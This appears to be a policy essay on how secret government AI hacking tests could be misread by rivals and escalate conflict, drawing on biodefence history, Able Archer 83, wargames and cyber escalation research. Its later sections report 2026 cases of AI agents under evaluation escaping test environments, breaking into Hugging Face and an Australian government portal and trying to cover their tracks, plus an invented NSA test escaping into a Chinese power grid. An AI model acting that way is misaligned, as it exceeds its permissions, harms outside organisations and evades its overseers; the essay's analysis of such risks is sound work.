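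A government uses the biodefence form to state whether it has a programme and to summarise the programme's aims and funding. The government also describes the main facilities, including their location, laboratory space, staff numbers and the types of germs studied there. The form does not require experimental results.

Governments face no penalty for failing to submit a declaration. In 2023 a little over half of the treaty's 185 members submitted one, and for most of the scheme's history the share was lower. A small United Nations office in Geneva collects and distributes the declarations but has no power to check their accuracy. Some governments publish theirs, while others share them only with fellow members.

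The United States had presented its declarations as a model for others, yet it left out all three projects. One explanation is the wording of the form, which covers facilities that devote "a substantial proportion" of their resources to the national biodefence programme. A small project at a site used mainly for other work could therefore not have to be declared. The Bush administration also seemed to imply that the declarations covered only the Defense Department, which would excuse the CIA but not the omission of Bacchus, a Defense Department project.

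Poor coordination was probably also part of the reason the government didn't declare the work. Former Clinton officials told Miller and colleagues that the Pentagon had never reported Bacchus to the White House, and that nobody had briefed Clinton on any of the projects.

Many officials also wanted secrecy for its own sake. In the summer of 2001 the United States had rejected a draft agreement that would have added compulsory declarations and inspections to the treaty. Opponents of the draft said inspections would show adversaries where the country was most vulnerable. Administration officials told Miller and colleagues that protecting the secret projects was a significant reason for the rejection, but a Pentagon spokeswoman flatly denied any connection.

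### The argument over making threats to study them

American biodefence research grew quickly after the 2001 anthrax letters, and debate about it grew too. Tucker (2004), in *Biological Threat Assessment*, applied the security dilemma to this work. He argued that outsiders respond to capabilities because they cannot see intentions, so a country that engineers germs to prepare defences against them may prompt its rivals to do the same. Those rivals might begin with defensive work and later drift into making weapons, and secrecy would increase these risks.

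Tucker also doubted that defenders would learn much from the work. As far as anyone knew, terrorists were using crude methods, and scientists who try to imagine an enemy's next weapon tend to imagine what they would build themselves. Someone could also steal the new germs, most likely an insider, who could carry a culture out in a small vial.

*Biodefense crossing the line*, a commentary by Leitenberg, Leonard and Spertzel (2004), was harder for officials to dismiss as the work of outsiders, because Leonard had helped to negotiate the treaty and Spertzel had worked at the Army's biodefence institute before leading the UN's search for Iraqi germ weapons. They were responding to an Army officer's talk at a military conference on pest control, which described plans for a new federal biodefence centre. Its subjects would include genetic engineering of germs, their behaviour in the air and new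 ways to deliver them. The three argued that some of this work could amount to developing weapons under the name of threat assessment, and that other countries would certainly see it that way. The officer's slides had been freely available online, but the link no longer worked by the time the commentary appeared, and removing a public document after people have read it is likely to make them suspicious.

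Defenders of the research mainly replied that nobody can measure a threat without having it to hand. In the 1980s the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, had justified a proposed test chamber by saying that the Army must test its protective equipment against known or suspected Soviet germs. Colonel Gerald Parker, an official responsible for the new centre's work, promised that its staff would not make germs more harmful merely to see what would happen, but said they might do so if they had reliable information that somebody else had already done it.

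Parker and Tucker disagreed less than this exchange suggests. Tucker accepted that a government might occasionally have to test its vaccines against an engineered germ that another country had already made, provided that the president authorised it after a review by several agencies. He objected mainly to inventing new threats. Project Jefferson would arguably have met his standard, since the Russian strain had appeared in a scientific journal. But Parker's promise relied on secret intelligence about what others had done, so outsiders could not tell whether his staff were keeping that promise.

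Tucker wanted the United States to declare every biodefence project, including the classified ones, but leave out details that would help an attacker. He also proposed joint research with allies and reviews by officials from outside the agency doing the work. *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* went further, concluding that threat-assessment projects make biological attacks more likely by weakening the international norm against deliberately causing disease. This claim is hard to test because nobody can observe how states would have behaved if the projects had never existed.

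### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then expanded its weapons programme, so it would have been a serious mistake to assume from the American case that its secret biodefence work was innocent. Ken Alibek, who was second in command of the programme's civilian arm, Biopreparat, defected in 1992 and told Congress about the programme in 1998. According to his testimony, *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations* (Alibek, 1998), more than 60,000 people worked on the programme by the late 1980s, and it had stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax.

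The programme's managers prepared defensive explanations in advance. Alibek described a plan to move the official Soviet stock of smallpox virus to a laboratory that was already doing weapons work on it, to give the laboratory a respectable reason for holding the virus. Its scientists would then study the virus's genes, research with a real medical use, and present their genetic engineering as vaccine research. Western laboratories were using many of the same techniques to develop real vaccines.

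Another Soviet explanation closely resembles the case for Clear Vision. In a 1998 newspaper interview, a copy of which Alibek gave to Congress, General Valentin Yevstigneyev, who had headed the military side of the Soviet programme, said that Soviet workers had built copies of small American germ bombs. They had tested them on an island in the Aral Sea to learn what kind of cloud they made and how to defend against it. On its own, this explanation is no less plausible than the CIA's, but the rest of the Soviet programme makes it hard to believe. The base where the workers built the bombs was also, according to Alibek, producing anthrax by the ton.

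American analysts had suspected that base, at Sverdlovsk, since the mid-1970s, when satellite photographs showed tall incinerator chimneys, cold stores, animal pens and double fences. In 1979 anthrax leaked from it and killed at least 68 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this credible for years. The deception continued as the Cold War ended. Documents in the National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) show Soviet leaders discussing the cover-up, and Alibek said that his colleagues hid what they could from British and American visitors in 1991. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, but officials under Vladimir Putin have since claimed that it was purely defensive.

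Many of those who worked on the Soviet programme believed they were keeping up with the Americans. Soviet specialists assumed that the United States had secretly kept its own programme, according to the Los Angeles Times (2007). In December 1991 Alibek visited Fort Detrick, the former centre of American germ weapons work, and later said that what he saw on the trip convinced him the Americans had stopped.

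American intelligence had helped to create that mistake. A Soviet general secretly working for the United States passed Moscow false reports that the Americans were continuing the biological weapons programme they had just given up. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas spent more than a decade interviewing former Soviet weapons scientists for a history of the Soviet programme. They think such stories may have led to a huge expansion of Soviet anthrax work, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

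However, a mistaken belief about America explains only part of the programme. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, also points to Soviet biologists who had fallen behind in genetics and used military arguments to get money for it. He warns that Biopreparat's staff, even its managers, lacked the clearances to know why the leadership made its decisions, and the records are still secret. Their memories are therefore good evidence of what they believed, but much weaker evidence of why the Politburo acted.

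### Russia's claims about Ukraine

In March 2022, shortly after invading Ukraine, Russia accused the United States of running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories. Since 2005, the United States had been helping those laboratories store dangerous germs safely and detect outbreaks, through the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon agency that had built the Bacchus factory. This work grew out of efforts to secure what the Soviet weapons programme had left behind.

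In the summer of 2022, Russia called a formal consultative meeting of the treaty's members, only the second in the treaty's history. Cuba had called the first in 1997, when it accused the United States of dropping crop pests from an aircraft. Russia's meeting ended in Geneva on 9 September without agreement on whether the United States and Ukraine had answered its questions.

Russia then became the first country to use the treaty's procedure for complaining to the UN Security Council. It proposed that the Council's fifteen members form a commission to investigate. On 2 November, Russia and China voted for the proposal. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal needed nine votes in favour, so it would have failed even without the three vetoes.

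Parts of the American programme had been public for years. Anyone could read the 2005 agreement between the two governments, and many of the scientists published their results. Other countries could compare Russia's claims with this information, which probably helped to keep Russia from getting the votes it needed. It is hard to say how much it helped, because many governments would have distrusted a charge that Russia made against a country it was invading. Openness also did not persuade the ten abstainers to vote against Russia.

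Openness did not stop Russia from making accusations, and Russia even used public material to support them, including American contracts and a US patent for a drone that would release infected mosquitoes. When Victoria Nuland, a senior American diplomat, told a Senate hearing that Ukraine had biological research facilities and that she feared Russian troops might seize them, Russian officials presented her remark as a confession.

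This looks much more like an accusation made for advantage than an honest error, and such accusations have a long history. In 1985 the KGB told allied intelligence services that it was spreading a story that AIDS came from secret American weapons experiments, according to History News Network's *Lessons From Operation 'Denver,' the KGB's Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign*. Yevstigneyev hinted at the same story in his 1998 interview. *Russian disinformation related to biological weapons, 1998-2021* (2021) lists later examples, including a Russian scientist's claim in 2003 that the SARS virus was a synthesis of measles and other viruses. Still, some Russian officials may have believed parts of what they said about Ukraine, since many of their predecessors had believed in a secret American programme.

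### What carries over to AI tests

The press revealed the American projects, so officials had to explain their purpose after readers had already heard the worst interpretation. An AI test could easily become public the same way. To explain it, officials would need to know what their own agencies had been doing, which the Clinton White House did not know. American AI testing involves more than ten agencies, and no public document shows that anyone keeps a complete list of the classified tests.

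Leitenberg thought intelligence agencies should stay out of biodefence, because their involvement immediately arouses suspicion and other agencies could do the work. That advice is harder to follow for hacking tests. Civilian testers could run some of them, but much of the government's expertise in breaking into networks is at the NSA.

Tucker's distinction between studying an existing threat and inventing a new one is more useful. Testing a model that a company has already built is like testing a vaccine against an existing strain. Training the model further to make it more dangerous is closer to engineering a new germ, and a rival has more reason to object to it. However, Tucker thought terrorists were years away from engineering germs, whereas someone who stole a model could retrain it quickly. AI testers therefore have a better reason than biodefence researchers did to study threats that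 don't exist yet.

One of the main differences between germs and AI models is what a copy can do. Germs multiply too, but whoever steals a culture still needs a laboratory, skill and time to turn it into a weapon, whereas a copied model works as well as the original as soon as it is running on suitable computers. A government also gives up less by deleting a commercial model than by destroying its anthrax, because it may be able to get another copy of the model the same day. Possessing a model reveals less about a government's intentions, since a model that the NSA tests may be on sale to millions of people.

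AI tests also leave far fewer physical traces. In 1993 American military intelligence listed about forty features that distinguish a germ weapons plant from a legitimate one, including guard towers, refrigerated bunkers and equipment for filling weapons. Even physical signs did not settle the question at Iraq's al-Hakam plant, which UN inspectors first visited in September 1991. One inspector was fairly sure that it made germ weapons, but his colleagues read the same evidence differently, and they were still arguing three years later. A hacking test may take place on a few racks of computers in an ordinary data centre, and the same computers could be doing something else the next day.

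Finally, no treaty defines a forbidden AI test. The Biological Weapons Convention is vague about research, but its members have renounced the weapons themselves, so a stockpile of germ bombs would violate it. States have made no such promise about hacking, and the United States openly maintains a force that does it. If a rival accused the United States of testing AI for attack, it could not cite a treaty or call a consultative meeting, and the United States could not reply that it had given up such attacks.

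## Could a misreading lead to escalation?

No government is publicly known to have attacked another, built up its forces or broken off talks because it misread an AI test. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, nonetheless warns that as civilian and military bodies test the same models, states find it harder to tell one use from the other, and that the misunderstandings could lead to unintended escalation. The evidence for or against this is indirect and comes from surveys, wargames, the record of cyberattacks between states and a Cold War exercise that historians still argue about.

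A misreading could do harm in four ways, at very different speeds.

A rival that mistakes a test for weapons work hires more hackers and collects more exploits, and the testing government notices and does the same. This arms competition is slow because budgets and recruitment take years, which leaves time to correct the mistake. But by the time the two sides correct it, each has a real programme that the other has good reason to fear.

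Sabotage or theft may take months to prepare and then happen overnight. The rival might copy the model and the test tasks, or damage the computers that run them.

A misreading could lead to escalation most suddenly through misjudgement in a crisis, perhaps long after the test has ended. Suppose an official has believed for two years that an American test produced a weapon against his country's command network. If a communications link fails during a confrontation over Taiwan, he may blame that weapon, and he may have only minutes to advise his leaders.

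Loss of cooperation on safety is slow and easy to miss because it consists of omissions, such as governments not warning one another about a dangerous model.

### Arms competition and the limits of empathy

Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tested whether imagining the other side's point of view helps when rivals arm because neither sees how threatening it looks. In survey experiments on the Chinese and American publics, published in 2024, they found security-dilemma thinking in both countries, and more of it among the Chinese respondents. Taking the other side's perspective did change which policies people preferred, but it often moved them towards escalation instead of cooperation.

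*Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), a study for the US Army War College, concludes that when people already feel threatened, taking an adversary's perspective can make their security-dilemma thinking worse. This is probably because they fill in the other side's view from what they already believe, imagining fears if they think the rival is frightened and hostile plans if they think it is hostile. Abbe wants analysts to look for information that could prove them wrong, but little of it is available when a test is classified.

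Abbe also reviews research suggesting that Americans are quicker than East Asians to explain what people do by their character and slower to consider their circumstances. An American analyst with this habit might hear of a Chinese hacking test and conclude that China is aggressive, without considering that China needs to protect its hospitals from hackers. However, the research is mixed. In one experiment, American students often forgot that their partner could not see some of the objects in front of them, while Chinese students almost never did. A similar experiment with British and Taiwanese adults found the same biases in both groups.

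The experiment by Kertzer, Brutger and Quek is more relevant than most because it involved the two countries most likely to misread each other's tests. But it was not about AI tests, and its participants were members of the public, who do not set military budgets. Their lack of political power may matter less than it seems. In 2022 Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results, each with one result from political elites and one from ordinary citizens, and found that political scientists exaggerate the difference between the two groups.

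Officials usually decide in groups, which may make a first mistake harder to undo. Kertzer and three colleagues had people judge an adversary's resolve, either alone or in small groups. The groups began with higher estimates and changed them less when new information arrived. Resolve is not the same as hostile intent, but if groups judge intent in a similar way, a committee that at first mistook a test for weapons work would be slow to change its mind after a reassurance.

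### Sabotage and theft

The best-known argument that states would sabotage one another's AI programmes comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in 2025. The paper argues that the first state to build superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task) might dominate all the others or lose control of the system. Rivals could accept neither outcome, so they would "act to disable threatening AI projects" (quoted in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*). They might start with spying and covert interference in a model's training, then turn to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort.

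Because every state would expect this response, none would race for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They think it could be stable if states made clear which actions would bring which response, built data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happened inside them.

A hacking test is far from a bid for superintelligence, but news of a test could change a rival's estimate of how close such a bid is, particularly if the rival hears that an unreleased model did alarmingly well and cannot examine it. The AI Frontiers article criticises the sabotage argument because this kind of deterrence depends on states being able to observe one another's progress, and progress in AI is hard to observe. A rival may miss a real bid for dominance, or it may respond to ambiguous signs, which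 classified testing adds to, by sabotaging a project that was no threat to it.

Whether a rival would act also depends on how it expects AI to develop. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), another OpenAI paper, considers a state that is permanently behind and must choose whether to cripple the leader's AI or wait. If AI improves gradually as developers add computing power, the state loses by attacking and can tolerate waiting. If a small lead can suddenly become decisive, the state has much more reason to strike first.

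Pruet and colleagues add a case in between, "spiky" AI, which has extraordinary ability in a narrow field such as cyber security. Classified hacking tests measure that ability, so a leaked score could persuade a rival that a sudden jump had occurred, even if AI was improving gradually in every other field. Pruet and colleagues also argue that a government is less likely to act pre-emptively if it believes it has time to respond. Whether a rival panicked would therefore depend partly on whether it thought it could repair its networks before they were attacked.

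A rival would gain little by sabotaging a test. The developer would have other copies of the model, so wrecking the testers' computers would cause a delay of perhaps a few months and risk the confrontation the rival wanted to avoid. Theft is more tempting, because a test site may hold an unreleased model without its safeguards, tasks written by intelligence officers and a set of working exploits. A rival would want these even if it understood that the test was defensive, so a misreading would only strengthen an existing motive. The theft could also be misread. Buchanan's argument about intrusions implies that testers who found a foreign hacker in their network could not tell whether the hacker had come to copy the model or to destroy it.

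### Able Archer 83

In November 1983 NATO officers in Western Europe practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Their exercise, Able Archer 83, took place on paper and over the radio, without real weapons. NATO held an Able Archer exercise every year, but this one came when tensions with the Soviet Union were high. In September a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people. Soviet leaders also feared that the Pershing II missiles the United States was about to station in West Germany could destroy their command posts within minutes. Since 1981 the KGB had been running Operation RYaN, a worldwide search for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear first strike.

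During the exercise, Soviet commanders put aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert and readied some of them to carry nuclear weapons. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was spying for Britain, reported that Moscow had sent its foreign stations an urgent message wrongly claiming that American bases had gone on alert. Leonard Perroots, the head of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, noticed the unusual Soviet activity and advised his commander not to raise the American alert level.

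American officials later disagreed about how great the danger had been. In 1984 an intelligence estimate concluded that Soviet leaders did not really expect a war. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outsiders who review intelligence work, criticised that estimate. The board thought the United States might unintentionally have put its relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger" and that Perroots had made a lucky decision without knowing how serious the situation was. The government kept the board's review secret until 2015.

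Several historians doubt there was much danger. Simon Miles, who worked in the archives of former Warsaw Pact countries, argued in 2020 that Soviet and allied intelligence services followed the exercise closely and knew it was one. In his account, Operation RYaN was still being assembled and could not have driven Soviet decisions. Nobody has produced a record of the Soviet leadership discussing an imminent attack that week. Both sides may be partly right, because commanders can ready their aircraft as a precaution without believing an attack is coming. Most of the Soviet records that could settle the matter are still closed.

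Able Archer rehearsed a nuclear attack in real time during a tense period, so it looked far more threatening than an AI test in which a model attacks a simulated power company. But Soviet analysts had watched the exercise in earlier years, whereas a rival that learns of one secret AI test has nothing to compare it with. The Americans took more than six years to produce an official account of how alarmed the Soviets might have been. A government whose AI test had frightened a rival might also not find out in time to do anything about it.

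### A wargame with secret exploits

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) studied how people behave in a nuclear crisis when they believe one side can hack the other's launch systems. They ran a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams at locations including the US Naval War College, Sandia National Laboratories, and sites in Norway, Thailand and Argentina. About 71% of the players were Americans, and more than half were senior professionals.

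Each team played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a quarrel with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario the neighbour stirs up an uprising in a disputed region and claims the territory. In the second it invades and considers using nuclear weapons first. The researchers randomly gave each team an exploit against the neighbour's nuclear command network, a vulnerability in its own, both or neither. They described the exploit and the vulnerability in almost the same words, saying that an attack would probably work and would stop the victim from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown time.

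| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| An exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| An exploit and a vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| A vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

None of the teams with only a vulnerability used nuclear weapons, although many theorists would have expected them to be the most dangerous, since they might lose their weapons by waiting. Most of these teams said the vulnerability had made them more cautious. However, some vulnerable teams gave junior commanders the authority to launch, or planned to automate the decision, so that nobody could disarm them by hacking the network, which increased the risk of accidental war.

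The exploit made teams bolder. In the second scenario, 82% of the teams that had only an exploit used it, as did 92% of those that also had a vulnerability. About 30% of the teams without an exploit still wrote one into their plans. Nineteen teams combined hacking with other kinds of attack on the neighbour's nuclear forces. Players received the same warnings of uncertainty about the exploit and the vulnerability, but they tended to trust the exploit and play down the vulnerability.

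A rival that misread a hacking test would be in roughly the same position as the vulnerable teams, which also had only an intelligence report to go on. If real governments behave like the players, the rival would be more likely to loosen control over its weapons than to launch them. The testing government could be in the position of the bolder teams if its leaders mistook a high score on a cyber range for a reliable weapon. In a crisis, that mistake could be more dangerous than the rival's.

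These results need some caution, partly because the researchers deliberately made the exploit more powerful than a real one would probably be. Only 9% of teams, about ten at most, used nuclear weapons in the second scenario, so a few different decisions would have changed the figures in the table. The teams also had no live opponent, so the game could not show two sides frightening each other in turn.

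In early 2023, CSIS ran crisis simulations, described in *Algorithmic Stability*, with players who all had at least ten years of national security experience. It randomly varied how much they knew about the extent of a rival great power's use of AI in national security. This had no observable effect on their strategy, which suggests that the kind of uncertainty a secret test creates may not matter much once a crisis has begun. But no model at the time could do what Mythos reportedly does, and the players might take a rival's AI more seriously today.

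Most of the newer research is about AI in command systems rather than how people would react to a test. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) reviews dangers that arise when armed forces use AI, such as machines that miscalculate and warfare too fast for people to control. Kenneth Payne had AI models play the leaders in simulated nuclear crises. An article in War on the Rocks praises his design but objects to the sweeping conclusions that commentators drew from the study. His results concern how models behave as leaders, so they are not evidence of how a government would respond to news of a test.

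Schneider (2026) argues that nuclear command networks with a few central hubs are efficient but can create incentives for deliberate escalation, while complicated networks entangled with other systems make accidents more likely. A rival whose launch orders all passed through a few hubs would therefore have more reason to fear a foreign hacking test than one with many separate links. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls for more experimental wargames on AI and nuclear danger. Adding one in which players learn of a rival's secret test and have to decide what it means would cost little.

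### How often do cyberattacks escalate?

States have been hacking one another for decades, and no cyberattack is known to have started a war. In a 2019 paper for the Cato Institute, Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen used data on cyber actions from 2000 to 2016. They found few aggressive attacks that aimed at a decisive result, and concluded that attacks neither provoked nor deterred further attacks.

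*What do we know about cyber escalation?* (Jensen and Valeriano, 2019) goes further, arguing from simulations and surveys that cyber operations give leaders a way out of a confrontation. This fits the events of June 2019, when Iran shot down an American drone. President Trump called off airstrikes at the last moment, and American hackers reportedly attacked Iranian military computers instead.

The public also seems to treat cyberattacks as less serious than physical ones. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed almost 1,100 Americans, recruited online, about an imaginary attack on an American power plant. The design that Schneider (2018) presented had nine versions of the attack, combining three methods (hacking, conventional weapons and nuclear weapons) with three kinds of damage. In an early account for Good Authority, Kreps and Schneider reported that when the attack killed thousands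 of people, 42% of respondents supported retaliatory airstrikes if the attackers had used hacking, 55% if they had used conventional weapons and 62% if they had used nuclear weapons. They published the full study in 2019.

If the researchers divided the sample evenly, only about 120 people read each version, so the percentages are rough. And 42% is still a lot of support for bombing another country. *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace* (Leal and Musgrave, 2023) found that Americans favour answering a cyberattack in kind. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) describes a survey of 2,025 people in which support for retaliation depended on how certain the government was about who had attacked. All of these people were reacting to an attack. A test that harms nobody should provoke people much less, and a rival's public may never hear of it.

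Erica and Shawn Lonergan attribute the restraint to the weaknesses of cyber operations. A state that wants to retaliate may not have access to a suitable target at the time. The effects of an attack are uncertain and usually limited. Using an exploit may reveal it, so the attacker may prefer to save it. Since cyberattacks have seldom done great damage, responding to one with bombs looks disproportionate.

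The past cases predate today's AI, and Valeriano and Jensen's data stop ten years before Mythos. AI weakens some of the Lonergans' reasons more than others. If a model can quickly find a way into a network, a state will more often have the means to retaliate, and if the model can easily produce new exploits, the state will worry less about losing one by using it. But better AI does not remove the uncertainty about what an attack will do to an unfamiliar network, and so far victims have usually been able to repair the damage. That last reason would fail only if attackers began to cause lasting harm on the scale of bombing. AI may therefore make cyberattacks more frequent before any of them leads to war.

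Another reply does not depend on AI. In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), Jason Healey and Robert Jervis argue that cyber operations have different effects in peace and in crisis. Since the end of the Cold War, these operations have mostly relieved pressure, because they give leaders a non-lethal way to act. In an acute crisis, they create more chances for provocation and mistakes, and each side's reaction can feed the other's. If Healey and Jervis are right, a record that comes mostly from quiet years is a poor guide to a crisis, when a misread test would matter most.

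*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), by Ben Buchanan and Fiona Cunningham, considers a crisis between the United States and China. A government that found an intruder in its networks during such a crisis might think an attack had begun. James Acton's *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* lists three ways a state could wrongly conclude that its nuclear forces were under attack: it could mistake spying for an attack, malware could spread into nuclear systems by accident, or it could blame its opponent for a third country's actions. Each mistake starts with something happening on the state's own network, so a test that stays on its test range cannot cause any of them. But officials who already believe that the test produced a weapon would make these mistakes more easily.

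### Cooperation on safety

Governments have broken off talks about shared dangers to protest about other matters. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled several military meetings with the United States and suspended talks on climate change. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. China objected in both cases to things the United States had done openly, so no misreading was involved. A government that believed it had discovered a secret weapons programme would have a stronger complaint.

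A misreading would harm cooperation on AI testing, which is one of the easier subjects for rivals to work on together because both would gain from learning early that a model was dangerous. If Chinese officials came to see American AI testing as a cover for the NSA, they would suspect that any test the Americans offered to share was a trap, and might wonder whether their answers would help someone attack them. Chinese scientists might then find it risky to attend a workshop with CAISI's staff, even if their government never announced a ban.

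A government that stops talking to the testers also loses its best chance of finding out that it was wrong. Its officials may still believe the misreading when a crisis comes, and by then they may not know anyone on the other side well enough to call.

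## If a test reaches another country's computers, how can an attack be ruled out?

A government that reads about a foreign hacking test can take weeks to decide what it means. If it finds the AI model inside one of its own power companies, it has to decide much faster, and it has much better reason to think it is under attack. In 2026, models under test or in training got into real computer systems several times. As far as anyone has reported, none of these models reached systems in China or Russia, and a government was running the test in only one case.

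### The 2026 cases

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations that its staff had set up wrongly. The earliest was in April. Malicious software from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Meta has also revealed that its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) took part in autonomous hacking, according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Leader*.

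The largest incident began as an OpenAI test of hacking ability. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 agents that should have stayed inside an isolated test environment broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not detect what its agents had done until 19 July, three days after that announcement, according to AND Magazine's *Part 2*, a commentary that draws on OpenAI's account and on press reports. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, wrote that AI developers had long expected such an incident and that the best engineers still don't know how to prevent one.

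In June an OpenAI agent had also got into an Australian government portal that holds statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the Australian authorities until September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public on 24 September. UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (2026) reports that the agent opened public and non-public files, but that investigators found no breach of patients' confidential data. Hall's *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere* describes the agent's research work for OpenAI as an internal test. The Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* suggests that this may have been the first time a frontier model hacked a government of its own accord. In November the Australian government published 18 recommendations, which include making companies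 report dangerous AI behaviour.

The one government test was run by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). On 28 July, staff were testing the institute's own security when their monitoring picked up unusual data leaving its research systems, according to the Chinese edition of UA.News. The institute counted 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. It found that other models also tended to take unauthorised actions in similar situations, and it is still studying why.

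The United States and China may have come close to a clash over AI. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, connects the confrontation with the military use of AI rather than with a test.

The known victims could all assume that nobody had meant to start a war with them, because Australia is an American ally and Hugging Face is an American company. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, asked in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 15 November what would happen if AI agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure instead. He thought it was unclear how either government would "assure the other a deliberate attack was not underway", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

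### The first 48 hours

As an invented example, suppose the NSA is testing an unreleased model on a cyber range that imitates an electricity company. A contractor has left one machine on the range connected to a commercial cloud service so it can fetch software updates. On Friday evening in Maryland, which is Saturday morning in China, the model gets out through this connection and into a server at a Chinese electricity company. It causes no damage or power cuts.

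| Hours since the intrusion | What the Americans know | What the Chinese know |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The test seems to be going normally | Nothing |
| 3 | The same | Somebody is inside a server close to the control system, working very fast from an address that belongs to an American cloud company |
| 6 | The same | State security officials have taken over the case and told other power companies to search their networks |
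| 14 | The night shift has noticed traffic leaving the range and stopped the test, but does not know where the traffic went | The intruder has gone quiet |
| 22 | The model reached a Chinese power company | A second company has found older malicious software, which may or may not be connected |
| 30 | The White House knows, and officials disagree about whether to admit to a secret test | Leaders have a report that describes a probable American attack |
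| 48 | They have called Beijing, or they are hoping that nobody noticed | They have an explanation to check, or they are preparing an accusation |

Fourteen hours is optimistic. OpenAI took about eight days from the start of the Hugging Face attack to detect it.

When the Americans stop the test, they think the danger is over, but the Chinese investigators may think that the intruder has suddenly gone quiet because it has finished its preparations and is waiting for orders. The malicious software at the second company makes things worse, because investigators who search hard for an attacker often find one, even if it is unrelated.

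Investigators can learn little from the American address, because hackers from many countries rent American servers. Nationality can mislead in other ways too. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), when the American agents attacked Hugging Face, the company turned to a Chinese model for help with its defence because it found another American firm's model too restricted.

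The investigators are unlikely to reach a firm answer within 48 hours. In November 2026 a series of outages hit American airlines, banks, Microsoft services and an internal NSA network. After about a week, senior officials told Congress they had found no evidence that the outages were connected or caused by cyberattacks, according to ASPI's *US officials find no cyberattack behind a week of outages* (2026). Those officials were examining systems in their own country and could question the people who ran them, but Senator Jack Reed still called for an independent investigation of the halt in air traffic.

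### Telling an accident from an attack

In this example, the intruder's actions are the most useful evidence. If the model was still looking for the range's hidden string after it got out, the power company's records would contain searches for a file that no power company has. A spy would have no reason to look for it and would be more likely to copy network plans and leave a way to get back in.

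Attempts to hide an intrusion are weaker evidence that someone ordered it than they seem. The agents that attacked Hugging Face often tried to cover their tracks, although nobody had told them to attack anything.

American records could confirm the explanation. The model's instructions would name only machines on the range, and the time when the testers stopped it would match the time when the intruder went quiet. If the Americans name the hidden string before the Chinese have told anyone what they found, the Chinese can check it against their own records and know that the Americans did not invent the answer to fit. An attacker could still have planted those searches as a cover story, but that would mean preparing to be caught and giving up any more useful work that didn't fit the story.

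Timing also changes how much an explanation is worth. Suppose that Chinese officials, judging from the intrusion alone, think there is an 80% chance that it was deliberate. They expect the Americans to report an accident before anyone complains half of the time. They expect them to do the same with a deliberate intrusion, passing it off as an accident, only 2% of the time, because they would lose the access they had gained. If the Americans call first, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the intrusion was deliberate:

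(0.8 × 0.02) / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.016 / 0.116 ≈ 14%

If China complains first, the same explanation is much weaker evidence, because almost anyone would then claim it was an accident. If the Americans would say so 90% of the time when it was true and 60% of the time when it was false, the probability of an attack falls only from 80% to about 73%.

The advantage of calling first depends on the callers not knowing that China has found them. If attackers knew they were about to be caught, they might falsely claim an accident more often. If they did so 10% of the time instead of 2%, an early call would leave the probability at about 44%.

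Proving that the intrusion was an accident would not explain what the test was for. Chinese officials could accept that nobody meant to enter the power company and still ask why the NSA was practising on a copy of one. If the range turned out to imitate a Chinese network, the Americans might regret explaining. Any government could also use the same excuse for a failed spying operation, so China would have reason to demand good evidence even if it believed the Americans this time.

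### Who could call whom

The quickest useful call might be a complaint from the Chinese company to the American cloud company, rather than a call between diplomats. The cloud company could disconnect the server without knowing anything about the NSA.

China's national computer emergency team could also contact its American counterpart, CISA. But the person who answered at CISA might not have clearance to know about the test. That person would say in good faith that the United States was not running any such operation, and when the truth came out, the Chinese would think CISA had lied.

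The American and Chinese defence ministries have a direct telephone link, but either side can decline to talk, as the Chinese defence minister did in February 2023 after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The NSA and China's Ministry of State Security, which would know most about this incident, have no publicly known line to each other.

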